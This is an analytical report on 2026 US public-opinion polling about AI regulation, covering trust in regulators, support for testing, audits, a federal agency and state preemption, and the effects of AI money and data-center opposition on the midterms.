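That may be too strong. Every institution can score 100% when people rate each one separately, but when they must pick one, the shares add up to 100%, so five answers average 20% whatever voters think. If every voter wanted the industry, the states and Congress all involved and trusted them almost equally, a rate-each question would give all three 100%, and a pick-one question would give each about a third. The December result looks much like that.

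The December results would look the same, though, if a third of voters trusted only the industry, a third only the states and a third only Congress. The May ratings rule out such a division over who should have a role, but not over whom voters trust. The Tech Oversight and Pew questions each asked people to rate their trust in a single institution, and trust was below 50% in both. So the question format explains why no one got more than 28% in December, but the 85% in May also depended on asking about responsibility rather than trust. Asking voters to rate their trust in each institution would probably have produced much lower numbers.

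The tech industry came first partly because Fox split the federal government into Congress and the president. Together, those two drew 35%, 7 points more than the industry. Adding the states brings the total for government to 61%. These sums are rough, because someone who trusts Congress most may trust the president least. The top three answers were also too close to rank, since a 4-point gap in a sample of this size could be due to chance.

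Fox also gave no "none of these" option. A voter who distrusted everyone on the list had to pick the least bad option or say that AI should not be regulated. Some of the 11% who chose no regulation may therefore have been rejecting the listed regulators rather than regulation itself. That would help explain why, five months later, at most 6% of voters said that none of the three institutions had any responsibility.

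In December, according to Balara, women and young people both leaned toward the tech industry as the regulator, yet both were also especially likely to want slow, careful development. Choosing the industry as the most trusted regulator evidently does not mean wanting it to move fast, and may only mean trusting Congress even less.

The states did well in December for a similar reason. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) shows that 52% of adults thought the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI and 15% the states, while 33% were unsure. In Fox's question on trust, the states were slightly ahead of Congress and only 9 points behind Congress and the president combined. The polls sampled different populations, but the contrast is large. Many people seem to think regulating AI is a job for the federal government but trust their state government at least as much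 to do it.

Navigator Research changed the list more in its October 2026 poll, which let people pick the three institutions they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry were the most popular choice, at 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, at 33%. AI companies and an international organization were each chosen by 21%, and 17% trusted none of those listed.

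AI companies did worse in Navigator's poll than the tech industry had in Fox's December poll, even though Navigator let respondents pick up to three options and Fox allowed only one. The comparison is imperfect because "AI companies" is a narrower term and the polls were ten months apart. Still, Fox's respondents probably chose the industry for its expertise, since it was the only option outside government. When Navigator offered experts who did not work for the companies, respondents preferred them by a wide margin.

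### Neither party has gained much from the distrust

Most people disapprove of how Trump has handled AI, but that has not given Democrats a large advantage. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and Ortutay and Sanders reported that few thought either party was better at handling it. A week later, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) also found that most people disapproved of Trump's handling, but that Democrats had only a small lead on trust, with many people unsure or trusting neither party.

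The question's format again has a large effect. NBC News interviewed 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, according to The Washington Times (2026). Particle.news' *NBC Poll* reported that 20% said the Republicans would handle AI better, 19% said the Democrats, 33% said neither and 24% said the parties were about the same, which means 57% did not choose a party.

Fox asked about the parties seven weeks later and pressed anyone who called them equal with "If you had to say one way or the other…". In the topline from Fox News (2026), 51% chose the Democrats, 46% the Republicans and only 3% neither. The follow-up question drew answers from many people who would probably have told NBC they had no preference.

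The Democrats' 5-point lead on AI was within the margin of error. It matched their lead in the same survey on voting for Congress, 52% to 47%, which suggests that voters pushed to choose a party on AI mostly named the one they already supported. On issues where a party has a reputation of its own, the gap was far from the congressional one, with Democrats leading by 21 points on healthcare and Republicans by 16 on border security. Fox News attributed part of the Democrats' edge on AI to independents, who favored them 54% to 46%, but the sample included only roughly 160 independents, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

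Two September polls differ on which party has the advantage on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) called this the party's only bright spot in the survey. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. Rasmussen's polls have tended to favor Republicans, so that does not explain the result.

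Rasmussen was interviewing while the AI company leaders' call for a slowdown was in the news, and Trump's opposition to it might have helped the Democrats. But the AP-NORC and Navigator polls came later and found little or no Democratic advantage. So many people have no real preference that small differences in wording or sample can put either party ahead.

### Would voters like the rules they got?

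Low trust in government could plausibly mean that voters want someone outside politics to regulate AI. It could also mean that they like the idea of regulation but would dislike the federal rules that Congress or a president produced.

Navigator's result on independent experts is the most direct evidence that voters want an outside regulator. A regulator that neither party controls is also popular. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency. Independent experts are a sensible choice for people who doubt officials' knowledge and suspect them of favoring Big Tech.

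But "independent experts" is an easy phrase to like, and Navigator's report doesn't specify who would appoint them, who would pay them or whether they could stop a company from releasing a model. Congress would have to pass a law to give them the power to block a release, and politicians would probably choose the experts. Independent experts were more popular than the alternatives, but 52% of people left them off their list even with three picks each.

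The voters who most want AI regulation often distrust the government that would write it, which is a reason to expect disappointment. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI in an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters. But 57% of all voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Democrats might well see a federal AI law signed by Trump as a favor to the industry, even if they would have supported the same rules from someone else.

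Republicans may be more receptive to Trump's rules. Only a third of them joined in the criticism of the administration, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll. Since 61% of them wanted stricter regulation, at least 28% wanted it and did not fault the administration, and this group would probably consider Trump's rules fairly.

That autumn, shortly before or during the six days of Reuters/Ipsos interviews, Trump announced that several leading AI developers had agreed to follow voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, as 商傳媒 reported. Independent audits are close to what Navigator's respondents said they trusted, yet a majority told Reuters/Ipsos that the administration was not serious enough. This is weak evidence that voters would reject federal rules, because the agreements set out no consequences for companies that broke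 them, many respondents may not have heard of them, and there was no earlier result for comparison.

The polls suggest that many people who distrust the government still don't want AI left unregulated. In Rasmussen's September poll, 64% of likely voters said the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, and 26% wanted it to stay out of the way. Combined with Fox's January result, this means at least 37% of voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI but did not want to leave it to the free market, if the two samples are comparable.

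So distrust seems to affect whom people want as the regulator more than whether they want one. It could still make any particular federal law unpopular, especially if voters associate it with one party. The polls on an outside regulator are more direct evidence, but that regulator does not exist yet, and voters might trust it less once a president had named its members.

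## Which rules do voters support?

Voters support most of the specific AI rules that pollsters have described to them. Large majorities want companies to test advanced models before release, undergo outside audits and meet independent safety standards, and about 80% of adults support creating a federal agency for AI. Opinion is less settled on whether Congress should override state AI laws, and the results depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. Support for safety rules also drops when pollsters say the rules would mean losing America's lead over China.

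Fox didn't define "regulation," so the evidence on which rules voters support comes from polls that name a rule. Groups that campaign for AI rules paid for many of those polls. A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything by pairing its favorite rule with an unattractive alternative, leaving out the objections, or publicizing the best number. Readers can check for this by seeing whether pollsters with no stake in the issue, or an opposing one, get similar answers.

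### Testing before release

A law on pre-release testing would have to specify who runs the tests, whether companies can refuse them, and whether the government can hold back a model that fails.

The week before the Fox poll, Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for ARI, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Of these voters, 47% strongly supported the federal testing plan that Trump was considering, 30% somewhat supported it, and 12% opposed it. ARI's question linked the plan to Trump and mentioned no objections, so the combined 77% is probably close to the highest support a testing plan would get from Republicans.

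A month later, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reported the views of 1,007 likely voters who had read arguments on both sides. AIPI paid for the poll, and its sister organization lobbies for AI oversight, according to AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026). Even so, the poll's question on testing by government experts fairly presented critics' concerns about too much government influence over private companies and slower American development. Voters supported the tests by 59% to 23%, and Republicans by 65% to 18%.

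Fewer Democrats (56%) than Republicans supported these tests, which is unusual for a question about regulation. In the same survey, 72% of each party supported a bill that would make companies test their most powerful systems before release. The same people answered both questions, so a different sample can't explain the 16-point rise among Democrats. The most likely reason is that the first question described what the federal government, led by the Trump administration in June 2026, was already doing, while the second described a law.

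Most voters also want testing to be compulsory. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 65% preferred required government review, while 22% preferred a voluntary system like the one the government was running. Support for required review was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%.

In ARI's survey, 81% of Republicans said the government should be able to delay the release of a model that national security experts had found to pose a serious cyber or biological threat. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults that the polling company funded itself, reports that a similar share, 80%, would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

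In both questions, the danger has already been established, but in practice a company would often dispute it. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. So around 80% would let the government stop a model that everyone agrees is dangerous, but only about half would clearly let it decide whether a model is dangerous when the company disagrees.

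### Audits and safety standards

In an audit, an outside firm examines the developer rather than testing its models. The firm might check whether the developer protects its models from theft, follows its own safety plan and reports accidents honestly. Auditors need a safety standard to measure the developer against.

Half of the Republicans in ARI's poll strongly supported mandatory third-party security audits, and another 35% somewhat supported them. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, which does not campaign on AI policy, 86% of adults favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

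These questions don't specify who would write the "independent" standards. When AIPI made people choose, they preferred standards that the federal government would set and check to standards that companies would write and check themselves, but by a smaller margin, 62% to 24%. Some people who like independent standards evidently don't want the government to set them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while only 54% thought the government should make the rules for private developers.

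Verasight found 89% support for making companies disclose test results for their most powerful systems, which is at least as high as support for any of these other rules. The California and New York laws take a similar approach.

| Measure | Poll and sample | Who paid | Drawback mentioned? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by government experts | AIPI, likely voters | AIPI, which wants stricter rules | Yes | 59% | 23% |
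| Law making companies test | AIPI, likely voters | AIPI | Yes | 71% | 13% |
| Federal testing plan | ARI, Republican voters | ARI, which wants stricter rules | No | 77% | 12% |
| Third-party audits | ARI, Republican voters | ARI | No | 85% | 7% |
| Independent review before release | Verasight, adults | The pollster | No | 89% | 11% |
| Independent safety standards | Quinnipiac, adults | A university | Yes | 86% | 9% |

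The majorities do not depend on who paid for the poll. In the table, the campaign groups generally have lower figures than the disinterested pollsters, whereas sponsorship bias would make them higher. Much of the difference comes from question format, since Verasight had no "not sure" option and AIPI did.

The sponsors' influence is easier to see in individual questions. ARI asked Republicans how the government should approach risky AI systems and offered two main answers: a safety review like the one for new medicines, or government approval before release. Together these drew 91%, but anyone who opposed strict rules could choose only "neither", so the result is weak evidence of how many Republicans want drug-style reviews. AIPI's report highlights the 86% who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The question gave no counterargument, and an off switch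 sounds like it has no drawbacks. AIPI's results on testing show lower support and are more useful.

The main industry-funded poll from this period, by the trade group TechNet, is all about which level of government should make AI rules. It has no question on whether companies should test or audit their models.

### A federal agency

A new agency would give the government permanent staff to write and enforce rules. Congress would have to create it, and the White House had asked Congress not to.

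*Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found 80% support nationally, with support from 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Neither the program nor its partners take positions on policy. The program then surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts between late May and late June. Support ranged from 75% to 83% across these states and districts, and was at least 66% among Republicans.

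Its respondents came from online panels that people volunteer to join, so the sampling is weaker than Fox's. The wording also gave the agency a fairly mild role: it would monitor AI programs, anticipate problems, define best practices and make recommendations, as well as enforce regulation. The published description doesn't mention a budget or the power to license models. AIPI asked about a smaller step, a law to make the existing testing center, CAISI, permanent, and told respondents that critics feared unnecessary bureaucracy. They supported it 64% to 17%, with almost no difference between the parties.

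The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* presented the Maryland survey as also showing support for a government test of whether AI models are safe. The proposed test was narrower. It would check programs that make important decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or an insurance claim, for privacy, security and unintended bias. Nationally, 78% favored the test, and 74% favored government audits of such programs already in use. Neither figure measures support for testing whether frontier models can help with weapons.

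### A ban on more powerful models

Stopping AI development is much less popular than regulating it. AIPI asked about a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, but they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

When the only alternative was no rule, 63% of voters chose to halt AI development, but only 21% did when they could also choose a milder rule. The lower figure is the better guide to what voters want because it excludes people who preferred the milder rule. In a September Quinnipiac poll that offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said companies should slow down.

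### State laws or one national rule

Supporters of federal preemption argue that dozens of different state laws raise companies' costs and slow innovation. Trump made this argument in his December 2025 order, according to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Opponents argue that Congress may remove the state protections and put little in their place. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation.

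Polls seem to support both sides of the debate over federal preemption of state AI regulations. TechNet (2025) reported that 75% of voters want a single national AI policy. Three days before TechNet's interviews ended, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reported that 57% opposed preemption and 19% supported it.

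The design of TechNet's questionnaire explains the poll's result. Morning Consult asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between a single national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", with no option for the undecided. Voters chose a national policy by 71% to 29%. They then went through statements about startups, China and more than 1,000 state bills, and nearly all the statements favored one national standard. When asked again, they chose a national policy by 75% to 25%, the figure TechNet publicized. Support rose only four points after the statements, but voters had already seen similar arguments before the first question.

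TechNet's summary also changed the meaning of one result. It reported that 68% thought state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect local governments to set.

Opponents of preemption describe it in their polls as taking power away from states. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports a question about putting a ban on state regulation into a military spending bill, which gives people a second reason to object. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, asked whether Democratic leaders should work hard to block "Republicans' policy to prevent states from regulating AI" or seek a compromise with the Trump administration. A few weeks after asking TechNet's questions in November, Morning Consult asked different ones for the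 Tech Oversight Project (2026), about an order that "restricts states from enacting their own laws".

In May 2026, the same group paid for polls in the districts of two House members who were writing a preemption bill. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% of likely voters in the California district and 63% in the Massachusetts district opposed efforts to "weaken" state laws on catastrophic risk. That wording makes support an odd answer, so 56% opposition is, if anything, low.

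YouGov (2025) ran its own poll five days after the Institute for Family Studies published its result. It asked 14,928 adults a simpler question, whether they would support or oppose "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI". Assuming YouGov listed the answers in its usual order, 34% supported this, 36% opposed it and 30% were not sure. YouGov had also conducted the institute's poll, so a change of pollster doesn't explain the 21-point difference in opposition. Much of the difference is probably because the institute's question mentioned the military spending bill and its poll sampled voters rather than all adults.

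| Poll | Position of whoever paid | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | For one national rule | One national policy or 50 state ones | 71% national, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Against preemption | Blocking state rules through a military spending bill | 19% support, 57% oppose |
| YouGov, November 2025 | None | Federal government blocking state AI laws | About 34% support, 36% oppose |
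| Tech Oversight Project, May 2026 | Against preemption | "Weakening" state laws on catastrophic risk | 56% and 63% oppose |
| AIPI, June 2026 | For stricter rules | Three options for state authority | 16% no state rules, 50% until Congress acts, 20% states set their own |

The AIPI question is the most helpful of these because it separates preemption now from preemption later. Half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law. AIPI adds the 20% who would let states set their own rules and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But it is just as reasonable to add the 16% who would bar state rules altogether, in which case 66% seem willing to let state regulation end once Congress passes a law.

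That reading also removes most of the conflict between the polls. Many people would like one national rule but don't want to lose their state's law before the national one exists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey fits this, since 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead. It is harder to say what voters would think of a weak federal law that replaced a strong state one. TechNet's "single national development policy" could be strict or lax, so people who wanted either kind could choose it.

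### Agreements with other countries

Respondents to the Fox poll split 51–49 on whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulations with other countries or act independently. Yet 77% of adults in the Program for Public Consultation's national survey favored working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs, and 79% favored a treaty banning weapons that fire without a direct human command.

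The questions differ mainly in the alternative they offer. "Act independently" is an appealing phrase, and a voter could pick it for most AI rules while still wanting a treaty on the most dangerous systems. For a treaty question, the only alternative is the status quo. AIPI's question falls in between. It likened shared safety standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, then gave the opponents' case, including the warning that China would carry on without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed and 19% unsure.

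Republican answers vary the most. About four in ten chose coordination in the Fox poll, 49% supported shared standards in AIPI's, and 78% favored the treaty in the Maryland survey. ARI found that 77% of Republicans supported an agreement with China, but its question described Trump making China accept "American rules" on matters such as terrorists' use of AI and the control of nuclear weapons. This looks like support for binding China more than for binding the United States. ARI didn't ask about an agreement in which both countries accepted limits and allowed inspections.

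So the 51–49 result is a poor guide to how voters would react to a particular treaty. The 77% probably overstates support for a treaty with organized opponents, and AIPI's 55% is a more realistic starting estimate.

### What happens when rules have a price?

The prospect of slower AI development barely reduces support for rules. Quinnipiac found 86% support with a question that mentioned this drawback. But the question is a weak test, because Quinnipiac also found that at least 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, and these people see slower development as a benefit.

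In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), majorities of both parties favored all five domestic rules even though respondents were receptive to the claim that regulation might harm innovation. But the polls cited here on testing and audits mention only general drawbacks like red tape, compliance costs and slower progress, not a specific loss that voters could picture.

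Losing ground to China would be a more serious drawback of regulation. In *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on an October poll of about 500 likely voters in each state. Inquire, a Republican firm, ran the poll and did not disclose who had paid for it. In Iowa, 85% supported government testing before release, as did 87% in Ohio. When asked to choose between "reasonable" safety measures, even if America was not always first in the AI race, and putting innovation first with fewer rules, 67% in each state chose safety. Republicans chose safety by narrower margins, 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio.

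The drop of about 20 points can't all be attributed to China, because one question was about a specific test and the other was about safety measures in general. The wording was also mild, since "not always first" could mean second place for a few months.

The result is closer to an even split when the question describes a harsher downside to strict rules. In March, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict rules were for 33%, and 23% were not sure. But in April, Swartz found that a majority supported stricter rules even if they might mean losing the lead in AI, so the result varies with the wording.

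In September, Politico's pollsters asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split, although 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI would destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

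## Has the demand for regulation affected elections or laws?

Voters' demand for AI regulation had produced no major federal law by 5 December 2026, and there is little sign that it decided many votes in the November midterms. Opposition to AI data centers had clearer effects, mainly because voters in dozens of places could restrict the centers directly.

### Urgent, but not a top issue

Fox did not ask how AI compared with other issues, but Echelon Insights did in a poll the same week. It surveyed 1,008 likely voters for the news outlet Puck on 14–18 May and asked them to name the two biggest issues facing the country. In Puck's *May 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% named AI and 52% named the cost of living. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), the share naming AI was again 4%.

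This question measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. If the Fox and Echelon samples are comparable, at least 74% of voters called AI regulation urgent but considered two other issues more important. These views are consistent, since someone who ranks AI third isn't counted in the 4%. Even in Echelon's poll, 67% of respondents expected AI to change life as dramatically as the internet and electricity did.

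Christopher Wlezien (2005) argued in *On the salience of political issues* that answers to questions about the biggest issue also reflect how bad people think the situation is, not only how much they care about the issue. A voter who cares a lot about AI but thinks the serious harm lies in the future may still name grocery prices. The figure for AI is higher when people can name more issues. When Navigator allowed five in October, 21% included AI. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But voters didn't have to rank issues to answer that question, and some may have been thinking mainly of jobs.

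Even voters who care about an issue may have no way to vote on it. *The American Voter* (Campbell, Converse and colleagues, 1960) argues that an issue can influence someone's vote only if the person knows about it, feels strongly enough about it, and sees one party as closer to their own view. AI regulation falls furthest short on the third condition, because many voters prefer neither party on AI and most supporters of both parties want safeguards. If both candidates promise to protect the public from AI, a voter has to choose between them on some other basis.

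Public opinion can change laws without deciding elections, because politicians try not to hand their opponents a popular cause. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion and policy between 1935 and 1979, and found that policy tended to follow opinion, especially after large and lasting shifts on salient issues. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) looked at 39 state policies and found that they matched majority opinion only about half the time. Salience was among the strongest influences on whether policy matched opinion.

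A regulation can have broad public support and still fail to become law. In April 2013, polls found that about nine in ten Americans favored wider background checks on gun buyers, but a Senate amendment to require them got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed.

Low salience also tends to help companies. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business lobbies are strongest on issues the public ignores, when lawmakers depend on their expertise and have little to fear from voters. If so, the rise in AI's salience during 2026 should have reduced the companies' influence. But by the autumn the companies were asking for different things, which complicates that prediction.

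### What voters told pollsters in November

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November. The summary of Fox's analysis, *Fox News Voter Poll* (Blanton and Balara, 2026), attributes the result to frustration over the economy, inflation, tariffs and the Iran war, and does not mention AI. *Fox News/NORC Study* (Connelly and Labow, 2026) found a similar pattern in voters' priorities for 2028, which included grocery prices, gas prices, healthcare and housing costs.

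CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI models, were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites NBC's exit polls for much the same finding.

The CBS, NBC and Fox reports probably don't confirm one another, since all three likely relied on the same interviews. According to the encyclopedia article *AP VoteCast*, the big networks joined Fox News and the Associated Press in 2025 in using a single survey by the research firm SSRS, and planned to use it again in 2026. The survey had almost 80,000 respondents, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), so chance is not a concern for the national figures. It is unclear whether the survey included any question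 about AI regulation itself.

The wording is a bigger problem, because voters asked whether an issue was a factor can say yes to every issue on the list. In an NBC poll in October, only 3% of voters chose AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, as Reason notes. Living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey before the election, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

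CBS News concluded that opposition to data centers helped Democrats, since most opponents of data centers voted Democratic. This doesn't show an effect, because Democrats won the election and their supporters would mostly have opposed data centers and voted Democratic anyway. To find an effect, a pollster would need to identify people who would otherwise have voted for the other party or stayed home. The same survey has better evidence against an effect, since most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

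### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy during the campaign. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic.

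Both sides had money from the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it went to elections. By late June, "pro-safety" groups, which wanted more regulation, had spent nearly $28 million, while "pro-innovation" groups had spent $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported.

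In March, Leading the Future backed the winners of three Republican House primaries with at least $500,000 each, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Its largest fight came in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, and Leading the Future may have contributed to his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

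Industry spending may even have helped supporters of regulation by drawing attention to AI. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He had an obvious reason to see it that way, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also reported that industry-backed groups had made the technology more visible to voters.

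After the primaries, both networks mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Bot Mutiny reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October but still had $34 million in cash. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

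The table covers five races in which AI groups spent heavily and voters had a real choice. The amounts and results come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Stan and White, 2026).

| Race | Spending by groups wanting lighter rules | Spending by groups wanting stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York District 12, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
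| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None listed | Graham lost |
| North Carolina District 1 | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout won the primary and lost the general election |
| Colorado District 8 | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama District 2 | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques won the primary and lost the general election |

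Every Republican in the table lost in November, whichever side of the AI debate had helped or opposed them. Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans backed by either side also lost the closest races. The national swing to the Democrats explains these results better than the candidates' positions on AI do. However, Pete Ricketts, a Republican whom Public First had supported in his primary, kept his Senate seat in Nebraska.

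The groups' overall win records are even weaker evidence of public opinion. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, which advertised wins in 86 of 93 races. The network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, so a high success rate would mostly reflect its ability to predict winners.

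In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The November results give no good reason to revise that judgment, but they do undermine the idea that opposing AI regulation is a safe way to win an election with the industry's help. Among candidates in competitive general election races, Leading the Future spent the most on Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

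### The fight over data centers

Data centers come much closer than AI regulation to meeting the conditions for issue voting. A voter can see the site, worry about the electricity bill, and know which county board will decide. Fox found in June that 67% of voters opposed a data center in their area. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), a Gallup report from May, found that seven in ten adults were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed.

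Opposition to data centers is only partly about AI. In June, Echelon asked voters about eight kinds of construction in their community. It found that 62% opposed a data center that would power "artificial intelligence", and 53% opposed one that would power digital services such as searches and video streaming. AI therefore seems to add about 9 points to existing opposition. For comparison, 57% opposed a nuclear power plant and 24% opposed an Amazon distribution center.

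The main complaints about data centers are local. Most of Echelon's respondents believed that data centers strain the power grid (78%) and use too much of the local water supply (74%). Fox News reported in July that voters opposed data centers in their area by a 40-point margin, and that the concerns were energy, water and pollution. People can have these concerns without having an opinion on whether the government should test AI models for dangerous abilities.

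Demand for regulation also doesn't imply a wish for federal action. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found in July that a majority of voters didn't want a data center nearby, but that they didn't want Congress involved either. Someone with both views could be among the 78% who called government action on AI urgent and still dislike most of the bills in Washington.

In November, 41 local ballots included measures on data centers, most of which proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. Opponents of data centers won 39 of them by Reason's count and 40 by Stan's. Measures usually get onto the ballot where people are already angry, so these places were not a random sample of the country. Still, the votes are the clearest case in 2026 of public opinion about AI turning directly into rules, without needing a party's support or a president's signature.

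The effect on candidates is harder to establish. Data centers featured in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states had long had Republican governors. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win, but a strong year for Democrats everywhere would have produced many of the same wins.

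Reason cites two pieces of evidence against a large effect. Before the election, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were working poorly. Afterward, an analysis of advertising found that Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than those who did not. That comparison is also weak, since candidates may have tried the message in harder districts. Reason's explanation, which fits the political science well, is that Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them.

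The best evidence for a partisan effect is an exit poll published by Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in the result. The poll, by Hart Research, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). An advantage on an issue also doesn't necessarily win votes. However, Long and Blaeser's *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (2026) reported in July, before the election, that opinion had become more divided by party. If that continues, data centers could become an issue on which voters see a difference between the parties.

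### Federal policy after the poll

The White House acted first but required little of AI companies. Trump's order of 2 June left the government's testing program voluntary, and the safety principles he announced with leading developers in the autumn were also voluntary.

People inside the AI industry then pressed for stronger rules. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Amodei made the September call for a slowdown, which Trump opposed because of China. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

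In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* described what a law might contain. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and allow evaluators on site. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

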